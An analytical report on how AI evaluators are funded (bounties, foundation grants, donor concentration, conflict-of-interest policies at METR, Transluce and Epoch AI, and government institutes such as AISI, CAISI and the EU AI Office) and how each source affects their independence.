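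Payers with far more money also paused their bounties. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty because AI was finding flaws faster than volunteers could fix them (HackerOne, 2026). Garland (2026) reports in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* that Google suspended its open-source bounty in the autumn. Google said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027.

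GitHub kept paying but split its programme in two. Newcomers get up to four submissions to prove themselves. Anyone who has reported one critical flaw, or several less serious ones, can join an invitation-only tier with much higher rewards.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

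OpenAI raised its security rewards instead, but it too now pays extra for high-quality reports and for loyalty, with bonuses that increase across five tiers.

These changes are a sensible defence against junk, but they also make bounties rely more on a small group of regulars whose income depends on staying in favour. A researcher invited by GitHub earns three or four times as much for the same flaw, so she has something to lose by criticising GitHub.

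AI safety bounties may cope better than curl did if they set a narrow test. OpenAI's biology challenge started with five fixed questions, so staff could run a submitted prompt and see whether it worked, although someone with the right training still had to judge the answers. Staff could not screen submissions this way if a bounty covered anything "harmful".

### What the money buys

A bounty suits a payer with a precise question about a defined target, such as whether anyone can get past a particular safeguard. It can attract people no evaluator would have thought to hire, like the Melbourne lawyer, and the payer owes them nothing if they fail. A contest with a fixed prize pool also makes the total payout predictable, though not the cost of triaging submissions.

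But a bounty cannot show that a model is safe. If nobody claims the $50,000, the safeguards may be strong, or the few people able to break them may have had better-paid work. OpenAI could make an unclaimed reward more informative by publishing how many people tried, for how long and with what experience. Salaried evaluators are paid even when a thorough search finds nothing, and they can report that result.

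Bounties also measure trends poorly. Curl received four to five times as many reports in the spring of 2026 as in 2024, mainly because the people looking for bugs had better tools. A fall in successful jailbreaks might reflect better safeguards, a smaller prize or the shrinking pool of skilled attackers that Fredrikson describes. Comparing this year's models with last year's requires running the same tests in the same way on both.

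The company also decides what counts as a finding. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories only case by case, and looks for a direct path to harm and a discrete fix. Evidence that a model gives slightly worse advice to women than to men would be unlikely to qualify, because no single fix would correct the problem. A foundation or a government could offer its own reward for that kind of evidence and let the winner publish it, but unless the developer had granted a safe harbour, participants would risk losing their accounts and perhaps being sued.

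## Grants from foundations and private donors

Grants from foundations and wealthy individuals now cover much of the cost of evaluators' salaries between findings, which bounties don't pay. The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors on where to give, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Evaluators get only part of its funding for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million to this work in 2025 and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

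### Restrictions and renewals

A donor can restrict a grant to a named project or leave it unrestricted, usually under the label "general support". Epoch AI has received both kinds from Coefficient Giving. In March 2026 it got $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centres, and in October it got $22.7 million of general support, which it can spend on whatever it thinks most important.

Suppose an evaluator has $2 million that it may spend only on testing whether models help people make biological weapons. If a staff member notices that a new model hides its mistakes from users, the evaluator must ask the donor's permission to move people onto that problem, or find other money. With general support, the director could move them the same day. Restrictions also let a donor quietly discourage unwelcome work. If last year's report on one subject embarrassed the donor's friends, the donor can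 offer money this year for every subject except that one.

Donors have good reasons to restrict grants. They can check that they got what they paid for, and a donor who cares about one question may not want to pay for work on others. But restricted grants often contribute little towards lawyers, rent or the months between projects, and an evaluator with only restricted grants may struggle to keep its staff.

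Most grants also end on a fixed date. Before then, the evaluator asks for a renewal, and a grant officer looks into its work and recommends an amount. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who investigated it, so two people can decide a typical renewal. This also lets it move quickly. For example, it approved an initial $10 million for a new institute of mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation.

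The length of a grant determines how soon a donor can punish an unwelcome finding by declining to renew. An evaluator that publishes such a finding is, on average, six months from its next renewal if its grants last one year and eighteen months if they last three. Eighteen months is long enough for others to test the finding and for anger over it to fade.

An evaluator also benefits from having several donors whose grants end in different years. If three donors each paid a third of the budget on staggered three-year terms, the evaluator with a budget of $16.45 million would lose about $5.5 million when one declined to renew, and it could operate on the rest while it looked for a replacement. With a single donor who paid for everything and renewed each year, it would have to close once its reserves ran out after a refusal.

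### Three policies on developers' money

METR, Transluce and Epoch AI test frontier models, and each has published rules about its funding. Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for overseeing AI systems, last updated its *Independence and Transparency Policy* in November 2026. The policy follows AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations that requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy.

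| | METR | Transluce | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Refuses it, but uses free tokens | May accept it; received none in 2025 | Accepts it for work it does with them |
| Gifts from developers' employees | Refuses them | Accepts them | Sets no limit on its funders page |
| What outsiders can see | Names of many donors, without amounts | Share of revenue from developers and their staff | Larger donors, with dates and most amounts |

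METR has become stricter about gifts from people who work at AI developers. In an earlier appeal, it was open to gifts from developers' employees if the givers were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half its funding. In March 2026 it told Transformer, a publication about AI, that it refused money from AI company executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any gift made "by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employee.

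That wording would apply to an employee who tells a charitable account to donate to METR, but probably not to one who gives to a pooled fund whose managers later choose METR. METR lists pooled funds among its supporters. The rule also concerns current employees, so a former executive or an early investor could still give under it. One of METR's donors is Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

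Outsiders cannot calculate how much METR depends on any one donor because it does not publish the amounts it receives. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) includes funding among the subjects that it sorts into six levels of secrecy. But the donors METR names are varied, and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

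Transluce accepts donations from employees of AI companies, which METR refuses, and publishes their share of its revenue. In 2025, OpenAI employees provided 6% and Anthropic employees 32%, all of it unrestricted. The combined 38% is below METR's former limit of half. Transluce sets no limit of its own, and its policy doesn't state how many people gave the 32%. The number matters because a single donor who gave a third of an evaluator's income could influence it with little or no explicit pressure, while forty modest donors would have trouble applying pressure together.

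Some of Transluce's other rules are strong. It accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control or puts a subject off limits, and it holds no shares in AI developers. Staff with a significant financial interest in a developer, including through a spouse, cannot evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses any money from the developer, its immediate competitors or their employees. Disclosing competitors' money matters because an evaluator supported by Anthropic's staff might be tempted to be hard on OpenAI, as well as to go easy on Anthropic. But Transluce counts donors as "developer employees" only if they worked at the developer when they gave, which excludes an engineer who left a month earlier with $20 million in shares.

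Epoch AI works openly with the companies whose models it evaluates. Besides its FrontierMath contract with OpenAI, it lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for Anthropic. Before accepting such work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything published, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that this will give it more money when its work matters most. The value of its reserves therefore depends partly on how well AI companies do, a kind of tie that Transluce rules out.

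### How much of Epoch AI's money comes from one donor

Because Epoch AI publishes amounts, anyone can check how concentrated its donations are. Its list runs from June 2022 to October 2026. Adding up every donation with a price gives these totals:

| Donor | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Five individuals | $1,400,000 | 2.8% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
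| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** |

Donors other than Coefficient Giving gave the remaining 4.4%, or $2.2 million. More than half of that came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $600,000 himself, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he also funds.

The list leaves out donations below $70,000, the size of a grant from Schmidt Sciences, and all fees for work done for clients. Coefficient Giving's true share of Epoch AI's income is therefore lower than 95.6%. But the missing income would have to exceed $45.6 million to bring that share below half, which seems very unlikely.

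Epoch AI has a dangerously small number of donors, and Coefficient Giving's share of donations may rise. Its latest renewal is worth $68 million over three years, and the October 2026 entry is almost exactly a third of that. If two more payments of the same size arrive and nobody else gives, the share will reach about 98%. However, this is the best kind of grant, since about 93% of what Coefficient Giving has given is general support and three years is a long commitment by the standards of the field.

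Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reports that many of the funder's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from a single source. A grantee that caps its largest donor at half of its funding can accept one more dollar from Coefficient Giving for each dollar it raises elsewhere. Under that rule, Epoch AI's $2.2 million from other donors would have limited its total donations to $4.4 million, instead of $50.1 million.

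Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it provides a "concentrated share" of AI safety funding and wants other donors to correct its blind spots. It says, for example, that it was slow to see that technical safety work had become more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already been paying for some. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving provided $400 million of the field's roughly $554 million in 2025, or 72%, and will provide about 56% in 2026 as other funders expand. These figures are rough, and the totals count some money twice because funders give to each other.

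### Evaluators, donors and developers as one network

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter asking frontier companies to rely on evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questioned whether the Forum's members qualify. He argued that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that those charities set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asked how people would react to a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

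Bak-Coleman borrows his standard from METR, whose staff must ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks the network as a whole fails this test. He expects the objections that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs, but answers that the problem is the structure and how it looks to the public.

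Moving company shares into a charity removes the donor's personal profit. But the charity can give away more when the shares rise, so its grantees still have a financial interest in the price.

Bak-Coleman's charts show many links, but not how strong each one is or whether any changed a finding. He used AI extensively to make the charts and invites corrections. His argument doesn't depend on a changed finding, since distrust alone can make an evaluator useless. But no evaluator could meet a standard that counts any shared acquaintance or past employer against them, and a funder needs to know which ties are worst.

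Critics most often mention Coefficient Giving's tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. A company spokesperson confirmed to Mathews and Goldman (2025) that he had joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay about this network, found no evidence that his new job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but asserted that nothing prevents such influence.

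Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant officers to list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and financial interests that might overlap with their grants, and to update the list at least once a year. Coefficient Giving's lawyers can then require an independent reviewer or take the officer off the grant. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards.

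One weakness of the rules is that they mainly cover ties to organisations that benefit from grants, so an officer with a close friend at Anthropic has to judge whether the friendship counts when considering a grant to an evaluator that tests Anthropic. Another is that outsiders cannot see what officers disclosed. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such relationships in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*.

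Tax filings from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, list Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky as an officer in 2021 and 2022 and as a director until November 2023. During that time, Open Philanthropy's grants to Redwood included two for general support, of $10.7 million and $5.3 million. This doesn't show that the grants were undeserved, and a donor may want a seat on the board to watch over its money. But having a funder's co-founder on its board makes it hard for a grantee to treat that funder as just one donor among several.

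Defenders also point out that the field is small. Most people who can test a frontier model have worked at a developer or trained alongside people who work at one. Even *Who Funds the Watchdogs* attributes part of the concentration to this shortage of skilled people. The shortage is a fair explanation for the ties, but it does not make a conflicted report more reliable.

Recusal can address one person's conflict of interest. Transluce can take an employee who holds Anthropic shares off an evaluation of Claude, but it cannot recuse its whole staff, whose salaries all come partly from Anthropic employees' donations. A ban on editorial control stops a donor from deleting a paragraph, but an evaluator hoping for a renewed grant may leave the paragraph out without being asked. Disclosure prevents neither the shared conflict nor this self-censorship, though it lets readers scrutinise the results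 more closely.

An evaluator's findings, when they exist, are better evidence of its independence than its policies. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment round in Anthropic, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered the company's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The cuts make it hard to argue that Tallinn's money stopped SaferAI from criticizing Anthropic, though they don't show what the scores would have been with a different donor.

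### When a large donor fails or stops

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud, along with its charitable foundation. The foundation had given or promised money to many AI safety groups. Some lost grants they had been counting on, and others had to consider returning money because it might belong to FTX's customers.

METR began inside one of these groups, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC announced in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that it had received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, had not spent most of it, and would set the whole sum aside. In 2024 it returned the money, minus legal and administrative costs, to the bankruptcy estate. ARC called this an easy decision because other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Open Philanthropy lists a $1.25 million general-support grant to ARC for November 2022, though the matching amount may be a coincidence.

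ARC survived FTX's collapse because it had unspent money and another rich donor. The collapse left the field more dependent on that donor. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* cites FTX to argue that one dominant funder is a single point of failure, since many organisations now rely on Coefficient Giving's assets and reputation.

A donor can also cause trouble without going bankrupt. Critics often cite Redwood, whose income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* confirm those figures:

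| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.90 million | $2.34 million | $11.56 million |
| 2022 | $12.05 million | $12.76 million | $10.85 million |
| 2023 | $10.04 million | $12.59 million | $8.30 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.92 million | $6.50 million |

The timing of grants explains the drop better than the collapse of FTX, which is an unlikely cause because it happened two years earlier. Open Philanthropy made its $10.7 million grant in August 2022 to cover 18 months, and followed it with $5.3 million in June 2023. Together these equal three-quarters of the donations that Redwood reported for 2022 and 2023. American charities generally record a grant as income when the donor commits to it, even if they spend it later, so reported donations can fall sharply after two large years even if no donor has withdrawn support.

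Still, Redwood's spending fell by 77% in 2024, and its salary costs fell from $3.3 million to about $740,000. At least four technical staff had already left during 2023, while income was still high. Some of the fall in spending may also have come from Constellation, an operation whose head was on Redwood's payroll in 2022 but not in 2024. Redwood kept going on its savings, which at the end of 2024 would have lasted more than two years at that year's rate of spending.

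Redwood's funding then recovered. In 2025 Good Ventures listed a $1.1 million grant to Redwood, restricted to collaborations with outside researchers. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's officers recommended giving it more than $70 million over two years. That is at least $35 million a year, about twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. An organization that shrinks and grows this quickly will find it hard to keep experienced people, and Redwood depended mostly on the same donor during both the decline and the recovery.

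### New wealth from AI companies' shares

Many more donors may soon appear, and many of them will own shares in the companies that evaluators test. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will also become millionaires, but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

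One percent of the Anthropic founders' giving pledge, at its November value, would fund 68 evaluation bodies for a year, each with the $16.45 million budget. But nobody can plan on this money yet, because the pledge is voluntary and revocable according to the company's securities filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the pledge at $37.8 billion in March 2026. Its value reached nearly $80 billion in October and $112 billion in November, and it could fall just as fast. The company also matches employees' gifts by up to three to one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the value of all this giving depends on the share price.

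An Anthropic engineer might own $10 million of the company's shares and give an evaluator $200,000 a year. If the evaluator published a serious flaw in Claude and the shares fell by 5%, she would lose $500,000, two and a half times her annual gift. She might believe in independent testing and keep giving, but other donors with Anthropic shares would lose money on the same day, so one report could offend many of them. If the whole industry slumped, their gifts would shrink whatever the evaluator published.

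Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review it, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. An evaluator that owns no Anthropic shares but depends on donations from people who do might technically meet that requirement.

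The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a similar source of wealth. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that it will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. Transluce treats the foundation's money as coming from a developer, which seems right, since the foundation's budget also depends on OpenAI's success.

New donors would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving only if they chose grants independently of it, and many will want advice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars to AI safety and governance within several years, but very few advisers can find and vet projects for them. Coefficient Giving already advises individual donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from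 donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. An evaluator with many donors could still lose most of its income if those donors relied on the same adviser and that adviser stopped recommending it.

METR will therefore forgo more money by refusing gifts from AI developers' employees as their wealth grows. The refusal may also become harder to enforce as more of the money passes through advisers and pooled funds. A pooled fund could help by keeping gifts from developers' employees in a separate account and paying evaluators of those developers only from its other account. Evaluators could then ask the fund to certify which account a grant came from.

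## Government institutes, grants and contracts

Government funding doesn't rise and fall with Anthropic's share price. Governments can also test a model against classified knowledge or pass a law that forces a developer to hand the model over, which no foundation can do. Several governments now run their own testing bodies, and some also pay outsiders.

### Three ways for a state to pay

Suppose a minister wants to know whether a new model could help criminals shut down the electricity grid. She can ask a government institute, whose staff will choose a method and report to her. She can offer grants for research on AI and infrastructure, and choose among the questions that academics propose. Or her officials can specify exactly what to test, and she can contract a security firm to do it.

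| | Who sets the questions | Who may publish | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own institute | Its staff, within the ministry's priorities | The institute, if the ministry lets it | A permanent team |
| Grant | The researcher, within the funder's theme | Usually the researcher | A paper, and sometimes a reusable test |
| Contract | The government | Whoever the contract names, often the government | Whatever the contract specified |

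AISI, the British institute, does its own testing and also gives grants. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million programme with awards of up to £200,000. That is enough for 25 awards at the maximum, each less than the yearly cost of one employee in the worked budget above. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help test general-purpose models, with separate lots for subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation.

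*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* proposes a way to decide whether a government, a government working with contractors, grant-funded outsiders or AI companies should develop a given test. It applies nine criteria in two steps to determine which of these candidates are capable of writing the test and which are suitable.

Few university groups could safely handle the correct answers to a test of whether a model helps people make nerve agents, so the only capable evaluators might be the government, its contractors and the developer. The developer has an obvious conflict of interest, which leaves the government and its contractors. But hundreds of researchers could test whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Welsh than in English, and a grant would be enough to fund the work.

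The working paper also recommends that governments help the wider market with public tools, accreditation, clear guidelines, and introductions between evaluators and companies. AISI already supplies one such tool, a free program called Inspect that other evaluators use to run their tests.

### Budgets and powers

The three best-known government bodies differ greatly in money and legal power.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
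|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Money | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | About €46.5 million to set it up |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Small, with recent departures | More than 125 in 2025, many not on testing |
| Access to models | By agreement | By agreement | Can compel it |
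| Publication | Publishes regularly | Told in June 2026 to pause its public reports | Bound by confidentiality rules in the AI Act |

AISI is by far the best funded of the national institutes for which figures are available here.

 

DSIT, AISI's parent ministry, gave it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million for each of the next four years. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI. If AISI spends the new money evenly over the three full years left in DSIT's plan, its annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

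The AI Security Institute (AISI) has no statutory power to demand access to a model, so it depends on agreements with developers, such as the research agreement with Google DeepMind that it recently expanded. It can test models with downloadable weights without permission, and it publishes comparisons between them and closed models. In one, it found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

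The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also works by agreement. By October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most of its record is under the older name. Its $10 million budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would cover only three-fifths of the worked budget for an evaluator with 40 staff. Despite its small budget, CAISI gets unusually good access to models. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses it, reports that developers frequently provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

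Only the EU AI Office can compel access. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model. The AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents don't show whether the company is obeying the law, or if the Office is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can require access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including access to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

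The AI Office still needs people who can design good tests. In a 2025 international exercise on AI agents, it ran tests that other institutes had designed, according to Adan and colleagues. AISI has plenty of testers but, unlike the AI Office, has no legal means of getting a model from an unwilling developer.

### CAISI in 2026

CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the Trump administration renamed it and was expected to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI, but the institute continued testing models.

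In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and gave no explanation.

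In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order on AI, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the order to pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

The pause drew criticism from the president's own party. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's officials had been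 asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let the White House soften or suppress findings, while others thought it might bring CAISI more influence and money.

CAISI still published some material after the reported order. NIST lists items from June and August about two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. An institute that can report on foreign models but not on American ones is of limited use to an American company deciding which model to trust, though it is still useful to the government. In its *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd's office praised CAISI for publicly showing how Chinese models compare with American ones.

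### The catalogue that nearly ran out of money

The US government has already let one shared security service, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, come within a day of losing its funding. The catalogue gives each publicly known software flaw a number. When a flaw called Heartbleed exposed passwords across the web in 2014, security staff could use the number CVE-2014-0160 to check that they were all fixing the same flaw. Anyone can use the numbers for free, and many security products rely on them. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the catalogue since 1999, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays for it.

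On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board in a letter that its contract would expire the next day. After the letter leaked and security experts protested, CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by eleven months. CISA later blamed contract administration and denied that there had been a funding problem, but users could have lost the catalogue either way.

People began looking for alternatives at once. Several board members announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would take over the catalogue and raise money from more than one source. In May, the EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own database, which European law already required. A Luxembourg response centre started a system that lets other organisations issue compatible numbers without a central authority. The European systems offer a partial backup if the original catalogue fails, but they don't provide funding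 for it, and security staff may have to match several numbers for the same flaw.

CISA argued in September 2025 that the catalogue should stay in public hands, but promised to consider more varied funding. Much of the effort in 2026 went into strengthening the American commitment, including a plan to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the catalogue from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

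CISA has also tried to improve the catalogue's quality as the number of flaws surges, but its changes do not add a second funder. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts sceptical of the agency's September plan, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to measure progress. A new framework for the programme followed, and by November O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, was asking what it would mean for businesses.

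The German government started the Sovereign Tech Agency in 2022, as the Sovereign Tech Fund, to support widely used open-source software that few people pay for. By late 2024 the agency had committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects. It usually pays maintainers under contract for specific work, such as fixing security problems or improving tests, and the resulting code is free for everyone. In 2023, for example, it committed €875,000 to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, the project that later lost its bounty funding.

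Germany is paying for a public good that mostly benefits foreigners, contrary to the simple theory of free-riding. It justifies the cost on the grounds that German companies and ministries rely on the same software. If Germany stopped paying, many projects would lose some planned work, but most would not face a sudden shutdown like the one the CVE catalogue narrowly avoided. A contract for one improvement doesn't keep a maintainer employed afterwards. The agency has since started a fellowship that pays maintainers for their continuing work.

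### Project grants and standing capacity

Evaluators that depend on project grants have the same difficulty. Adan and colleagues studied it in Africa, where few evaluators have other funding. They searched more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects from November 2022 to December 2025. Three researchers separately coded each project for who designed the evaluation, who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access, and how freely the evaluators could work. They then discussed and resolved their disagreements.

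Only two projects scored high on independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, tested speech recognition using about 20 hours of processor time paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. SAfriSenti, a South African project, used university hardware, some rented computing and volunteers, with no outside funding. Others designed their own tests but depended on technology companies to run them. Lelapa AI, in South Africa, used free Microsoft computing, and IrokoBench, a set of tests in African languages, combined credits from five short-term sources.

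In two medical projects, Africans supplied data or knowledge but had no part in design or analysis. Hospitals in five countries contributed ultrasound scans to a study led from Barcelona. The study used a single consumer-grade graphics card, so a lack of expensive computers cannot explain why the hospitals did not run it.

All 12 projects relied on temporary resources. Adan and colleagues conclude that project money can produce good individual evaluations but is poorly suited to building a lasting evaluator, which needs its own computing, a permanent team and a multi-year mandate. They found no African body with all three. Kenya's AI safety institute has a team and a mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing.

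The argument is plausible and consistent with METR's payroll, but the African cases can't prove it because they include no permanently funded evaluator to compare the projects with. The researchers also acknowledge that their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests, so it was bound to correlate to some degree with control of computing. They counted a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasted, so Sunbird's high score applies only to the grant period.

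The second dataset, which helps to check whether the problem is simply poverty, covers the roles of ten institutes in three international testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada is a rich country, but like Kenya it translated and analysed material and is not documented as having run models. It may have preferred that role. In the 2025 exercise on agents, the automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute was well placed to notice the Kiswahili errors, but it was using scoring tools that the lead institutes had built.

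### How independent public money is

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But governments also want AI companies to bring investment, jobs, and a lead over rival countries, and bad test results can make all of these harder to get.

The Treasury funded both the evaluation and the promotion of AI in a single announcement. It gave AISI £120 million, put £60 million into a fund that invests directly in British AI companies, and announced a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on it. Although the laboratory is separate from AISI and the credits cost the companies less than their list price, a minister who has just accepted them has a reason to worry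 about a harsh report on either company. The EU AI Office also both promotes and polices European AI.

Governments are also large customers of AI companies. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Buying AI can make a government more interested in testing it, because an army that relies on a model wants to know how the model fails. CAISI has an agreement to support evaluation at the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole federal government. But a government customer mostly wants to know about flaws for its own use, and may prefer to keep them secret from its enemies.

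Institutes have good reason to keep some findings secret. A report explaining how to get nerve-agent instructions out of a model would be dangerous to publish before the developer fixed the problem. But outsiders can't tell whether an institute withheld a finding because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. An institute could reduce that doubt by publishing the name of every model it tests, the risks it tests for and an overall result, while keeping its methods secret.

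Low pay is another weakness. In 2025 the main US federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, about $90,000 below the bottom of METR's current advertised range. AISI has recruited well despite British civil service pay. It lists a chief scientist and a research director whose past roles include leading teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Interesting work and good access evidently make up for some of the lost salary, but they may not do so for long at an institute where a new director can leave office within four days.

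AISI's closeness to ministers also has both an advantage and a drawback. Jade Leung, formerly head of governance at OpenAI, was AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would become vice-chair and advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Having someone in both AISI and government makes AISI's warnings more likely to reach people who can act on them, but it also makes it harder for AISI to publish something that makes the government's AI policy look reckless.

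### Statutes, settlements and boards

Defenders of public funding answer that good design can protect an institute from its own government. A multi-year budget at least helps with hiring, because AISI can offer an engineer a job knowing roughly how much money it will have in 2029. CAISI can't plan that far ahead. Temporary US government funding runs out on 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes funding levels for the following months as unsettled. AISI's figures are only plans, though, and a later budget could remove the £120 million the government added in October.

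In June, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted unanimously for a bill that would make CAISI harder to abolish by establishing it in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

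An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, and Congress must still vote it through each year. Legal existence alone would not have prevented the events of 2026 either, because a president can silence an agency without closing it. A stronger law would require CAISI to publish its results by a deadline, with a secret annex where necessary, so that an official would have to break the law to suppress a report. The US road safety agency shows that a government can routinely publish unwelcome results about a powerful industry. It buys new cars from ordinary dealers, so no manufacturer can refuse it access, then crashes them into walls and publishes the data. An AI institute can similarly buy access to a released model, but not to an unreleased one.

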